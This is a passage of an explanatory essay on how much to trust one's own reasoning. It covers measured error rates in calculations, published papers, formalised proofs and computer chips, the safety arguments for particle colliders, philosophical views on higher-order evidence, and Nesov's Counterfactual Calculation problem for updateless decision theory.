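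Even if the arithmetic is correct, a bad model can give a probability that is far too small. Suppose 130 million people vote, and a forecaster assumes that each independently has exactly a 52% chance of choosing a certain candidate. The probability of an exact tie is then less than one in 10⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰. If the candidate's share of the vote is instead equally likely to be anything from 45% to 55%, the probability is about one in 13 million.

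### Error rates for calculations, papers and proofs

Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on calculation errors in risk assessments, so they looked at simple calculations in hospitals. In studies of drug charts, staff got the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases. Risk analysts probably do better, but Ord and colleagues doubt the difference is many orders of magnitude, and they suggest a rate of one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations. They also cite a study of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found flaws in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying errors.

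A 1998 review of audits found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets. That figure is old, and it describes whole spreadsheets in everyday use, not single formulas. If about one formula in 470 were wrong, a spreadsheet with 1,000 formulas would have an 88% chance of containing an error.

They also used retractions as a rough lower limit on serious flaws in scientific papers. An older study had found that about six in 100,000 biomedical papers were retracted, but estimated that the rate would be between one and ten in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The measured rate has since risen. Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, examined 107 million journal and conference papers. They found that 0.12% of papers published in 2021 had been retracted, and that the rate had been doubling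 about every 5.6 years. Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens*, found large differences between fields. From 2000 to 2024, the rate was about 3 per 10,000 papers in physics and 32 per 10,000 in electrical engineering and computer science.

Retractions are now a poor guide to honest mistakes. Ord and colleagues cited a finding that 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were due to unintentional errors, but Zhou and colleagues report that systematic fraud, such as fake peer review, has become the main reason for retractions. Many papers with serious mistakes are never retracted. So 0.12% could be too high or too low an estimate of the chance that an honest calculation is wrong.

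The online essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* points out that there is little evidence beyond anecdotes about how often published proofs are wrong. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) provide some new data in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. They translated the main theorems of 50 papers from this leading journal into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. Seven papers had left out an assumption that the theorem needed to be true. Nearly all of these omissions were trivial, such as forgetting to exclude the case of zero variables. By October 2026, other groups had submitted computer-checked proofs of 40 of the 50 theorems.

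The error rate for theorem statements was 14%, in papers chosen partly because their statements were easy to translate. This rate does not measure how often the proofs are wrong, since a theorem can be true even if its published proof has a gap. The project also provides an error rate for careful copying by experts, because AI models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations after mathematicians had reviewed them all. The team corrected these mistakes before release.

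Automated checks of proofs also make mistakes. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, used language models to look for errors in tens of thousands of mathematics papers. They flagged between 3.6% and 13.6% of papers, depending on the field. These figures are weak evidence, because Rivin does not report how many of the flagged errors were real and gives error rates of both 0% and 6.1% for category theory. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes one false alarm. An early review reported an error in a proof, but the software that extracted the text had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned a probability of failure into a probability of success. The review had therefore criticised a formula that was not in the manuscript.

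### Error rates for computers

A faulty chip can produce a wrong result without warning while the program finishes normally. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 1,000 in every million chips in Google's data centers do this, with a range of 318 to 1,857 across 11 types of machine. They found these chips by extensively testing ones already suspected of being defective, and they regard the figures as lower limits because tests miss some faults. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022), from Meta, also gives a rate of about one device in a thousand. Earlier studies of faults caused by cosmic rays had assumed one in a million.

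Even a faulty chip usually computes correctly. Among processors known to be faulty, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,200 hours. If one chip in 1,000 is faulty, a randomly chosen chip will produce about one silent error per 1.2 million hours, so a one-second calculation has about a one in 4.4 billion chance of a silent error.

In the prime-number bet, this is close to the chance that a composite number passes 32 runs of a test that composites pass half the time. A silent fault that can change the final answer limits how confident the player can be, just as misreading does. A bug in the program is probably a bigger worry. Ord and colleagues mention a standard search routine in the Java programming language that had a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists.

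The hardware estimate is rough because it uses a median instead of an average and relies on outputs from tests rather than from a primality program. Tests can also miss faulty chips, and *SDCs in the Wild*, by engineers at ByteDance, reports that standard tests missed over 60% of defective graphics processors. According to the blog Computer Architecture Today, nobody has tight, validated limits on the rate of silent errors in actual use, which are hard to count because they trigger no warning.

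### The safety of particle colliders

Ord and colleagues apply their formula to two machines that collide particles at very high energies, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Some people feared that the RHIC might produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert all the Earth's ordinary matter into more of the same. The main reply was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have long caused similar collisions without destroying the Moon or the visible stars.

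A 1999 analysis used this reply to calculate a risk of less than two in a billion per year of operation. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had even a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

The argument did turn out to have a flaw. In 2005, when the RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected analysis put the risk from colliders at less than one in a trillion per year.

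With the LHC, the main fear was that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Ord and colleagues count this as a loss of at least 6.5 billion lives. If society accepts at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, then

Pr(X | not A) × Pr(not A) ≤ 1,000 / 6.5 billion ≈ 0.00000015

Suppose the chance that the safety argument is flawed is only one in 10,000. The chance of disaster if it is flawed must then be below 0.15%. They consider such a low figure too bold to assume without further argument, and conclude that the safety report should not settle the question. They stress that these numbers are only illustrations.

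Physicists had not published a probability for a black-hole disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main safety analysis, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a figure can describe the risk only if the physics is right. It is far smaller than any plausible estimate of the chance that the physics is wrong or was misapplied.

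### When the argument fails but the conclusion is true

An experiment can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. The result depends heavily on Pr(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues call the most difficult part of the formula to estimate. The table shows the result for different values of this probability in their first example, where the report's figure is one in a billion and the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed.

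| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Flawed arguments can have true conclusions. Most of the seven incorrect theorem statements that Browning and colleagues found needed only a small extra assumption. *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit* (2026) identifies errors in the computations behind a published proof, but explains that such an error means only that someone must correct the argument or redo the computation, and does not suggest that the theorem is false. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the collider argument, the new limit on the risk was 2,000 times lower than the old one.

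Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was far too low, and the Castle Bravo bomb was far more powerful than its designers had calculated. Theorems, however, often turn out to be true even when their proofs contain mistakes, perhaps because mathematicians often have other reasons to believe them before proving them. When an agent has no other support for a conclusion, it should expect a flaw in its reasoning to make the conclusion wrong more often.

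### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Scott Alexander's essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* applies similar reasoning to everyday beliefs. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999-in-a-billion chance of winning. This is the confidence inside the argument. Someone who knows nothing else about the election should be less confident, because political scientists misunderstand elections and programmers make mistakes more often than one time in a billion.

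Alexander argues that a flaw in the model removes the reason for departing from the prior probability, which he sets at 50% for the incumbent. Someone who trusts the model with probability 0.99 and would otherwise return to 50% should therefore be about 99.5% confident. This is his reply to the objection that a faulty model's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, so the errors should cancel out. The calculated probability is also so close to 1 that it has almost no room to be too low.

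In a fair lottery with a billion players, by contrast, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion, and doubts about how the lottery works should not change this. Someone might have rigged it, but Bob is no more likely to benefit than anyone else. In the formula, Pr(X | not A) is also one in a billion, so the total stays the same.

Alexander also derives a limit on how much one argument can prove. If an argument against X has a 99% chance of being sound, it can reduce the probability of X by at most a factor of 100. This follows if X keeps its prior probability when the argument is unsound, because the 1% chance of unsoundness then contributes 1% of the prior to the final probability. That probability can still be tiny if the prior was tiny.

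One objection is that the same reasoning can inflate any remote risk. Someone could claim that encryption software might destroy the world, then dismiss every proof of its safety because the proof might contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues consider a similar worry about dropping a pencil. They answer that without a plausible way for the pencil to cause a disaster, not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, so the expected losses are equal either way.

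Their answer works for pencils, but it doesn't provide a probability to use when a danger has some plausible mechanism. A chance of one in 1,000 is far too high for most catastrophes one could name, though it may sound cautious. If an agent gave that probability to each of 5,000 mutually exclusive catastrophes, the probabilities would add up to 5, when they can't exceed 1. It is usually better to ask how likely the catastrophe seemed before anyone argued that there was no danger. The chance that encryption software would cause a catastrophe was practically zero before anyone tried to prove it safe, so it would still be practically zero if the proof contained a mistake.

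Priors are harder to set for the collider, because its danger and its safety depend partly on the same physics. Some theories predict that the LHC could create black holes and also that these would evaporate almost at once. If the theories are wrong about evaporation, they may also be wrong about the black holes forming. A flaw in the physics would then remove some of both the danger and the reassurance. Ord and colleagues are right that someone has to estimate Pr(X | not A), but this seems a good reason to set that estimate lower than a general distrust of experts would suggest.

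Their own argument could be flawed too. They suppose, very pessimistically, a 90% chance that one should take the report's figure of one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that their revised figure of one in a million is right. The average is about one in 10 million, still 100 times the report's figure. Whether a change of that size should affect a decision depends on the stakes, as does the threshold for acting in the prime-number bet.

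### How independent arguments lower the total

No argument can rule out a flaw in itself, but a second argument can still hold when the first one fails. Suppose two arguments each limit the risk of catastrophe to one in a billion if sound, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. If their flaws are independent, both fail with probability one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000 when no argument holds, the total risk is about one in a million with one argument and two in a billion with both.

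Steven Giddings and Mangano used several lines of defence in their 2008 analysis of the LHC:

1. Several physical theories imply that any black holes the collider made would quickly decay.
2. If black holes do not decay, cosmic rays should have made similar ones. Those would be harmless while the collider's were dangerous only if black holes could quickly lose their electric charge, and current physics suggests that stable ones could not.
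3. If they are both stable and uncharged, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Adding steps to a single argument makes it more likely to fail, but each of these defences covers cases where the previous ones fail. They are not fully independent, because the same two physicists developed them and the second and third both rely on knowledge of cosmic rays. As with separately written programs, shared faults reduce the benefit. In the example with two arguments, suppose the second is also flawed in one in ten of the cases where the first is. The total probability is then about one in 10 million, which is ten times better than with one argument but about 50 times worse than with two independent ones.

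Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations and looking for different theories and models that give the same result. Repetition alone would not have helped with Castle Bravo, because leaving lithium-7 out of the yield calculation again would have given the same wrong answer. They also suggest having one team make the estimate and another look for flaws in it, and checking whether the method correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents.

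## Should one doubt an answer that was in fact correctly derived?

An agent can work out an answer correctly and then learn something that makes a mistake look likely, such as that it was short of sleep at the time. Philosophers call such information higher-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) defines it as evidence that bears on a believer's rational capacities, performance or evidential situation. An agent's tiredness does not affect whether 97 is prime, but it seems a good reason for the agent to be less sure that 97 is prime. This doubt comes from specific information about a particular occasion, unlike Hume's doubts about reasoning in general.

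### The restaurant bill and the fuel tank

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes five people who can all see their restaurant bill and agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. Two friends in the group do the sum in their heads. One becomes highly confident that each person owes $43, and the other becomes highly confident that each owes $45. They have divided bills this way for years and have nearly always agreed. When they disagreed, they were right equally often. Neither is unusually tired tonight, has had more wine than the other, or felt less sure than usual about the sum.

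Christensen thinks it is clear that both friends should become less confident. He also thinks each should now consider $43 and $45 about equally likely, though he finds this a little less obvious. Both points apply even to a friend who did the sum correctly.

Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, adapts a case from the philosopher Adam Elga. Aisha is flying a plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her dials, gauges and maps support one answer with a probability of 0.99, but she has to do a complex calculation to find out which. She concludes that she has enough fuel, which is the answer the readings support. Then she realises that her altitude puts her at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning. Pilots who do this kind of calculation at that altitude reach the correct conclusion only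 half the time.

### Treating oneself as a thermometer

Calibrationists hold that an agent's confidence in its answer should match how reliable it expects its reasoning to be. On this view, Aisha should lower her confidence from 0.99 to 0.5. Roger White explores a model of this kind in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009). A person can treat other people's beliefs like thermometer readings, as more or less reliable signs of the facts, and White asks whether people should treat their own beliefs the same way.

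Suppose each of the two friends in the restaurant gets 95% of bills right, their errors are independent, and they never make the same mistake. They will disagree on 9.75% of bills. Each friend alone is right on 4.75% of bills, and both are wrong on 0.25%. When they disagree, each answer therefore has a probability of about 0.49 of being correct. If the second friend were right 99% of the time, the probability would be 0.83 for her answer and 0.16 for the first friend's.

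White points out the uncomfortable consequence that nobody who accepts the model can trust their own conviction over someone else's without a prior reason to think themselves more reliable. He suggests that this may be less bad than it seems, for reasons to do with probability. According to Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, he proposes a rule for calibrating one's confidence but does not defend it.

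The philosopher Richard Foley sees the disagreement itself as a reason to discount the other person, because from one's own point of view that person has just made a mistake. But a beginner could then dismiss any number of experts only because they disagreed with him. He would be using the disputed answer to judge whether the experts are reliable.

A calibrationist must also account for the prior. When a procedure does no better than chance, Bayes' rule returns the agent to its prior, which need not be 0.5. Suppose a player of the prime-number bet starts with a 0.07 probability that its number is prime, correctly shows that it is, and then learns that its reasoning was no better than a coin toss. The player should return to 0.07. If its reasoning was instead right 60% of the time for primes and composites alike, the probability should be about 0.10. For Aisha, 0.5 is right only if the two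 answers seemed equally likely before she did the calculation.

### Does it matter who reasoned correctly?

Sliwa and Horowitz describe an anaesthetist, Anton, who has to choose between two doses, A and B. He studies the medical evidence and correctly concludes that B is right. The hospital's cook then tells him that he has eaten mushrooms that impair reasoning, and that doctors in this condition choose the right dose only 60% of the time. The cook is mistaken, but Anton has no reason to doubt him.

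Under White's rule, Anton should be 0.6 confident in B. His colleague Anna has the same evidence and hears the same warning, but she has wrongly concluded that A is right. Under the rule, she should be 0.6 confident in A, and she is no less rational than Anton. Sliwa and Horowitz object that the medical evidence then plays no part in what it is rational to believe. Even someone with no reason to doubt their own reasoning would count as rational under the rule if they misjudged evidence that gave a claim a probability of 0.8 and became 0.8 confident that the claim was false.

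Their alternative, Evidential Calibration, still uses the expected reliability of 60% but applies it to the dose the evidence actually favours. Anton and Anna should therefore both be 0.6 confident in B.

This seems a fair assessment of Anna's belief, but it doesn't help her decide what to do. If she tries to follow Evidential Calibration, she will apply the 60% to A, because she thinks the evidence favours A. She will therefore make the same choice under either rule, although the two rules imply different assessments of her.

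### Why correct reasoning might keep its force

Steadfast views hold that Aisha should remain 0.99 confident. Kelly (2006) argued that disagreement from an equally capable person need not undermine a belief based on a thorough examination of the evidence, and that keeping the belief might even be the only reasonable response. He has since accepted that higher-order evidence should have some effect.

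Michael Titelbaum argues for a steadfast position from the premise that it is never rational to hold a belief while thinking that rationality forbids it. Suppose the readings require Aisha to believe that she has enough fuel, but the warning makes it rational for her to think that they forbid this belief. It would then be rational for her to hold both beliefs, which the premise rules out. Titelbaum concludes that no evidence can make it rational to be wrong about what rationality requires.

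Another argument starts from standard probability theory. Schwarz points out that the probability of a hypothesis given certain data arguably has the same value in every possible world. Evidence that someone misjudged the data doesn't change that value, so it is hard to see why it should affect their belief in the hypothesis. The restaurant bill is an even simpler example, because if $43 is the correct share, its probability given the total is 1, regardless of how anyone reasoned.

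This argument assumes logical omniscience. An agent that has not reliably worked out the share may still consider an impossible state in which the same total comes to $45 each. The friend's answer is more likely in that state than in one where the share is $43, so it is evidence for $45 over $43, much as a "Yes" from a primality test is evidence that a number is prime.

Sliwa and Horowitz object that if Anton remains steadfast, he could reason that he must be immune to the mushrooms, because he is confident that B is right and his evidence supports it. He would be relying on the conclusion in doubt to dismiss the reason for doubting it.

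### Believing the answer while doubting the reasoning

Some philosophers avoid this by separating confidence in an answer from confidence that the evidence supports it. Sliwa and Horowitz call this level-splitting. On this view, Anton should stay highly confident that B is right but be only 0.6 confident that his evidence supports B. They attribute roughly this view to Brian Weatherson and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio.

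Defenders point out that one belief is about drug doses and the other is about the quality of Anton's reasoning, so evidence about one need not affect the other. They also see nothing odd about the parallel claim in ethics that someone ought to do something but ought to believe they have most reason not to do it.

Lasonen-Aarnio distinguishes between assessing a belief and assessing the dispositions behind it. Anton's belief may be right given his evidence, even though a disposition to ignore such warnings would lead to many bad beliefs.

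Sliwa and Horowitz argue that level-splitting would let Anton prove his reliability too easily. Suppose he correctly calculates doses for ten patients after hearing about the mushrooms.

1. In each case, he becomes highly confident of the dose he chose, because his evidence supports it.
2. He looks back and concludes that he got nearly all the doses right.
3. He had expected to get only about six right, and the chance of ten out of ten at 60% reliability is about 0.6%.
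4. He concludes that the mushrooms did not affect him.

Anton never checked a dose independently or found out what he ate. If he had kept his confidence at 0.6 for each dose, he would have estimated six correct doses, as he expected, and would have had no reason to think himself immune. Horowitz develops the argument further in her own work. The argument seems a serious objection to the belief that Anton should hold, but it does not undermine Lasonen-Aarnio's distinction, since one can still assess a belief and a disposition separately.

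### The best plan to follow and the best plan to make

Schoenfield compares the steadfast and calibrationist responses by their expected accuracy. One common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 or 0 and lower scores are better. If Aisha is 0.99 confident in her answer, her score is 0.01², or 0.0001, if she is right and 0.99², or 0.9801, if she is wrong.

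Suppose that on Sunday Aisha plans how to respond to what she may learn on Monday's flight. If the readings support "enough fuel", the probability that she has enough is 0.99, whether or not she is short of oxygen when she reads them. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that an agent maximises expected accuracy by planning to adopt its current probabilities conditional on what it will learn. This favours the steadfast response.

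Christensen once suggested that the relevant information might be "my reasoning is impaired now", which Aisha can learn about Monday only on Monday. Schoenfield extends the theorem to such information and finds that it still favours the steadfast response. As judged on Sunday, Aisha's learning this sentence on Monday shows only that she has hypoxia on Monday, which does not affect how much fuel is in the tank.

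Schoenfield rejects the reply that a pilot with hypoxia cannot follow the steadfast plan, because Aisha may not have hypoxia. She also points out that people ought to follow the evidence even when they know they probably won't, for example when they judge their own child's musical talent.

Her solution is to distinguish how well things go if someone follows a plan from how well they go if someone adopts it. A holiday on the moon would be more exciting than a camping trip, but someone who plans to go to the moon will probably spend the holiday at home. She and others question the assumption, set out in *Best Laid Plans*, that the rational plan is the one with the best results for an agent that succeeds in following it.

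The table applies this to three plans for how confident to be in the answer the readings support. If Aisha has hypoxia, she will apply the plan to the answer she thinks they support, and she will be right only half the time.

| Planned confidence | Expected Brier score if followed perfectly | Expected Brier score if adopted with hypoxia |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (steadfast) | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 (compromise) | 0.09 | 0.29 |
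| 0.5 (calibrationist) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both columns come from the same formula. If an agent puts confidence x in an answer that is right with probability r, its expected score is

r(1 − x)² + (1 − r)x² = (x − r)² + r(1 − r)

If a plan sets confidence c in an answer that has probability r of being right, its expected Brier score is (c − r)² + r(1 − r), where lower is better. The last term does not depend on the plan, so the best confidence is always r. For an agent that follows the plan perfectly, r is 0.99, and for a pilot with hypoxia it is 0.5. If such pilots were instead right 60% of the time, the best confidence would be 0.6, with an expected score of 0.24, compared with 0.39 for the steadfast plan of remaining 0.99 confident.

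Schoenfield's result depends on a strictly proper measure of accuracy, which she assumes without argument. On such a measure, an agent always expects its own probabilities to do best. If the score were instead the difference between probability and truth, a pilot with 60% reliability would expect a smaller error from the steadfast plan (0.40) than from a confidence of 0.6 (0.48). But that measure rewards exaggeration, since an agent that thinks a claim 60% likely would expect to do best by being certain of it.

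The choice of measure also matters when people disagree. Lam (2013), in *Calibrated probabilities and the epistemology of disagreement*, compares giving both opinions equal weight with keeping one's own. Judged by Brier scores, where lower is better, equal weight always makes a person more reliable. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.8, another gives it 0.4, and it rains. Their scores are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20, while their average forecast of 0.6 would have scored 0.16. An average forecast never scores worse than the average of the two scores, so forecasters with equal records both do at least as well by averaging.

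Lam's other measure is calibration. A well-calibrated person who gives rain a 0.7 probability on certain days, for example, will see rain on 70% of them. Equal weight generally makes one less reliable by this measure. Calibration alone seems a poor guide to action, because someone who gives rain its average frequency every day can be perfectly calibrated without knowing which days will be wet.

Schoenfield also assumes that hypoxia does not affect Aisha's ability to carry out the calibrationist plan. In an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen says he does not know how one should respond to excellent evidence that one has taken a drug that makes people wildly wrong about everything, including how to avoid the errors it causes.

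### Can a reasoner treat its own reasoning as an instrument?

In a 2025 draft, *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, Schoenfield returns to the conflict between calibrationism and standard probability theory. Ordinary instruments, such as colour vision, cause no such conflict. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the wall in the next room is red, sees that it looks red, and becomes confident that it is. If they then learn that their colour vision is no better than chance, Bayes' rule returns their probability to 0.5.

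She considers treating a pilot's reasoning in the same way. The pilot begins undecided about whether the readings support "enough fuel", becomes confident after doing the calculation, and becomes undecided again after the warning. But a plausible principle links confidence in an answer to confidence about what the evidence supports. By this principle, if the pilot should be undecided about what the readings support, the readings alone should leave the pilot undecided about the fuel. This contradicts the assumption that the readings alone justify high confidence.

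The problem remains if we assume that the readings support the answer only in combination with the pilot's judgement. The pilot judges that the readings support the answer, which is false on this assumption. A pilot who understood this could not sincerely make that judgement.

Schoenfield suggests distinguishing reflective confidence, which a person would have after careful and unlimited thought, from instantaneous confidence, which they would express within a few seconds. The pilot starts with an instantaneous confidence of 0.5 and treats the result of reflection as expert advice. When the pilot learns about the hypoxia, that advice loses its value and the pilot's instantaneous confidence returns to 0.5.

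This is similar to the case of an agent that is unsure what a computation will show and treats its output as evidence. The contradiction arises because "rational" has to describe both what follows from the readings and how the pilot should use a fallible calculation. A model with impossible states separates the two, because the agent can be unsure what follows from the readings and still have definite rules for responding to an output.

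Schoenfield presents her proposal as a description of what she does, not as a theory of ideal agents. It therefore doesn't meet the demand of many calibrationists, including Christensen, that even an ideally rational agent should respond to such warnings. She also discusses a 2025 proposal by Julia Staffel, who distinguishes the attitudes people hold while reasoning from those they reach at the end.

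### Should the pilot fly on?

Suppose turning back is worth 0 to Aisha, reaching Hawaii is worth 1, and running out of fuel is worth −20, perhaps because she could ditch safely but would lose the plane. Flying on has a higher expected value than turning back only if her confidence that she will reach Hawaii is above 20/21, or about 0.952. At a confidence of 0.99, the expected value of flying on is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20, or 0.79. At 0.5, it is −9.5.

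| Position | Confidence that she has enough fuel | Confidence that the readings support this | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrationist | 0.5 | 0.5 | Turn back |
| Steadfast | 0.99 | Close to 1 | Fly on |
| Level-splitting | 0.99 | 0.5 | Fly on |

The positions imply different actions only when the possible loss is between 1 and 99 times the possible gain. If running out of fuel would kill the pilot, the loss is surely more than 99 times the gain, so she should turn back even if her confidence is 0.99. If the loss is smaller than the gain, she should fly on under every position.

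The difference between making a plan and following it also affects the expected payoff. Suppose the readings are equally likely to support either answer, and Aisha plans to fly on whenever she concludes that she has enough fuel. The plan's expected payoff is about 0.40 if she always reasons correctly and −4.75 if she has hypoxia. Planning to turn back if she learns of hypoxia has a payoff of 0 in that situation, so it is the better plan for a pilot who may have it. She has to judge a plan by what she would actually do with every set of readings she might get, as when choosing a machine before seeing its input.

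Calibrationist and steadfast pilots also value a second calculation differently. Suppose someone on the ground, who has plenty of oxygen, offers to redo it without error. A calibrationist thinks the result is equally likely to favour flying on or turning back, so the offer is worth about 0.40 to her. A steadfast pilot is certain that the result will confirm her answer, so the offer is worth nothing to her.

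The offer is harder for a level-splitting pilot to handle. She thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the new calculation will show that the readings support "not enough". If she would then lower her confidence to 0.01, her average confidence after the calculation would be 0.5, so it is strange for her to be 0.99 confident now. If she would ignore the result, she would keep flying despite a calculation she knows is correct.

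A warning can also be uncertain. *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (Roush, 2017) takes a formula for adjusting one's confidence in light of one's reliability and extends it to cases where the evidence about that reliability is uncertain. It applies the extended formula to hypoxia. In the simplest case, Aisha can take a weighted average of the two probabilities. If h is the chance that she has hypoxia, her confidence should be 0.99(1 − h) + 0.5h. With the payoffs above, she should turn back once h exceeds about 7.7%.

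Someone who keeps their belief need not always act on it. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, argues that people can lose knowledge when a decision involves long odds, and often when they could easily check before acting. For example, he knows what he had for breakfast but would not bet on it at a billion to one. On this view, Aisha could keep her belief about the fuel, but it would no longer count as knowledge when she decides whether to fly on.

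Sometimes the dispute makes no difference to the choice. If Anton must give dose A or dose B immediately, and a mistake would be equally harmful either way, he should give B whether his confidence in B is 0.6 or 0.99. His level of confidence can affect what he should do only if he has another option, such as waiting for a colleague.

In the prime-number bet, a player can always decline to answer. Suppose a player correctly shows that its number is prime, then learns that only 90% of such conclusions are right when it is this tired. A steadfast player answers anyway and earns $2, while a calibrationist declines and earns $1. But over many such occasions the calibrationist does much better, because answering beats declining on average only if more than 999 in 1,000 answers are right.

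## Should an answer guide choices about cases in which it came out differently?

A tired player who correctly shows that a number is prime may still do better, over many such occasions, by planning to decline. Even when nobody is tired, the best plan can differ from the choice that looks best at the time. Vladimir Nesov's thought experiment Counterfactual Calculation (2011) shows this with a calculator whose error rate is known.

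### The calculator and the test sheet

A student has to say whether a number Q is even. The formula for Q is too complicated to work out by hand, and nothing suggests that Q is more likely to be even than odd. The student types the formula into a calculator that is right 99% of the time and makes its errors at random. The display shows "even", so the student writes "even".

A reliable predictor then asks about a case in which the student typed the same formula into the same calculator on the same occasion, but the display showed "odd". In every such case, the predictor will write on the test sheet whatever the student tells it now, regardless of what the student would have written in that case. What should the student tell it?

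One analysis is based on what the student has learned. After seeing "even", the student is 99% sure that Q is even. Q is the same number in the other case, so if "odd" is displayed there, it is probably an error, and the predictor should write "even".

The other analysis chooses the best policy before the student looks at the display. It weighs four combinations:

| Q | Display | Weight |
|---|---|---|
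| Even | "Even" | 0.495 |
| Even | "Odd" | 0.005 |
| Odd | "Even" | 0.005 |
| Odd | "Odd" | 0.495 |

The student's instruction takes effect only when the display shows "odd". In those cases, Q is even with weight 0.005 and odd with weight 0.495, so the predictor should write "odd". The sheet is then right with probability 0.99 overall. If the predictor writes "even" instead, the sheet reads "even" whatever the calculator shows, and it is right only half the time. With the payoffs of the $1,000 bet, writing "odd" would earn an average of $980, and writing "even" would earn an average of $0.

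Updateless decision theories choose in this second way. They rank whole policies using the probabilities the agent had at the start, and the agent keeps to the best policy whatever it later observes.

The recommendation seems less strange given how the predictor obtains its instruction. When the display shows "odd", the predictor has to work out what the student would have said after seeing "even". The student would have said the same thing whether Q was even or odd, so the instruction carries no information about Q, whereas the display does because it is right 99% of the time.

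In an ordinary bet, the best plan for an agent with a single probability distribution never conflicts with its best later choice. The two conflict here because what the student says after seeing "even" matters only in cases where the display shows "odd".

### Is it the same number in both cases?

Some participants in the online discussion of the problem asked whether Q had to be the same in both cases. If the other case involved a different number, the student would know nothing about it except that the display showed "odd", and both analyses would lead to "odd". Nesov replied that the formula and the calculator are the same, so Q is the same too.

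But the student can know that Q is the same in both cases without knowing which number it is. In a version with a coin, someone shakes a sealed box with a coin inside, and a scanner that is right 99% of the time shows "heads". The predictor asks what to write in the case where the coin landed the same way but the scanner showed "tails". The coin landed either heads in both cases or tails in both, and the policy analysis starts by giving the two possibilities equal weight.

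Nesov and the participant who proposed the coin agreed that it does not change the problem. However, all four combinations of coin and scanner are possible, whereas mathematics fixes whether Q is even or odd. The policy analysis therefore gives half its weight to impossible states.

### How the predictor selects the case

The right instruction also depends on how the display came to show "odd" in the other case. Several replies relied on this point, and the table compares the two analyses' recommendations under different assumptions.

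| How "odd" comes about | Student who updates on "even" | Best policy in advance |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary run on the same number, as in the original problem | "Even" | "Odd" |
| An ordinary run on a different number | "Odd" | "Odd" |
| The predictor overwrites a display that showed "even" | "Even" | "Even" |
| The predictor runs the calculator again on the same number and reports the result | Undecided | Undecided |

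If the predictor overwrites the display, "odd" is no longer evidence about Q, and only the original "even" counts. If it runs the calculator a second time and would have reported either result, the student has two equally reliable readings that cancel out. The analyses disagree only about the original problem, where the predictor would ask about the opposite display whatever the calculator showed, so the student learns nothing new about Q from the question. A student who suspected the predictor of seeking out calculators that had made mistakes would have reason to doubt the original "even".

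### Counting from before or after the display

Even a student who remains 99% sure that Q is even might not choose "even". One participant also considered how many cases the instruction would affect. The display shows "odd" in only 1% of cases if Q is even, but in 99% if Q is odd. The two choices are then worth the same, since "even" is worth 0.99 × 0.01 and "odd" is worth 0.01 × 0.99. The participant chose "odd" out of caution, because being wrong in a small share of cases seemed better than having an equally small chance of being wrong in nearly all of them.

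So the better answer depends on what the student takes into account. If the student considers just one other case and keeps their current 99% probability that Q is even, "even" is better. If they also weight by how often the display would show "odd", the two answers tie. "Odd" is clearly better only if they do this weighting and also return to the 50% probability they gave to Q being even before the calculation.

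Each analysis seems right about a different question. If someone asks what Q probably is in the other case, the answer is "even", because Q is the same number in both cases. If the predictor will apply the instruction in every case where the display shows "odd", a student who wants as many correct sheets as possible should plan to say "odd". Schoenfield draws a similar distinction between following a plan and making one.

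### When a proof replaces the calculator

Nesov also considered a version in which the student uses a much better method, such as a proof, that is wrong only one time in a trillion, and it shows that Q is even. In the other case, the student has only an old calculator that is wrong one time in ten, and it shows "odd". Nesov argued that an updateless student should still go with the old calculator, because before any calculation, the cases where it shows "odd" have a weight of 0.05 if Q is even and 0.45 if Q is odd.

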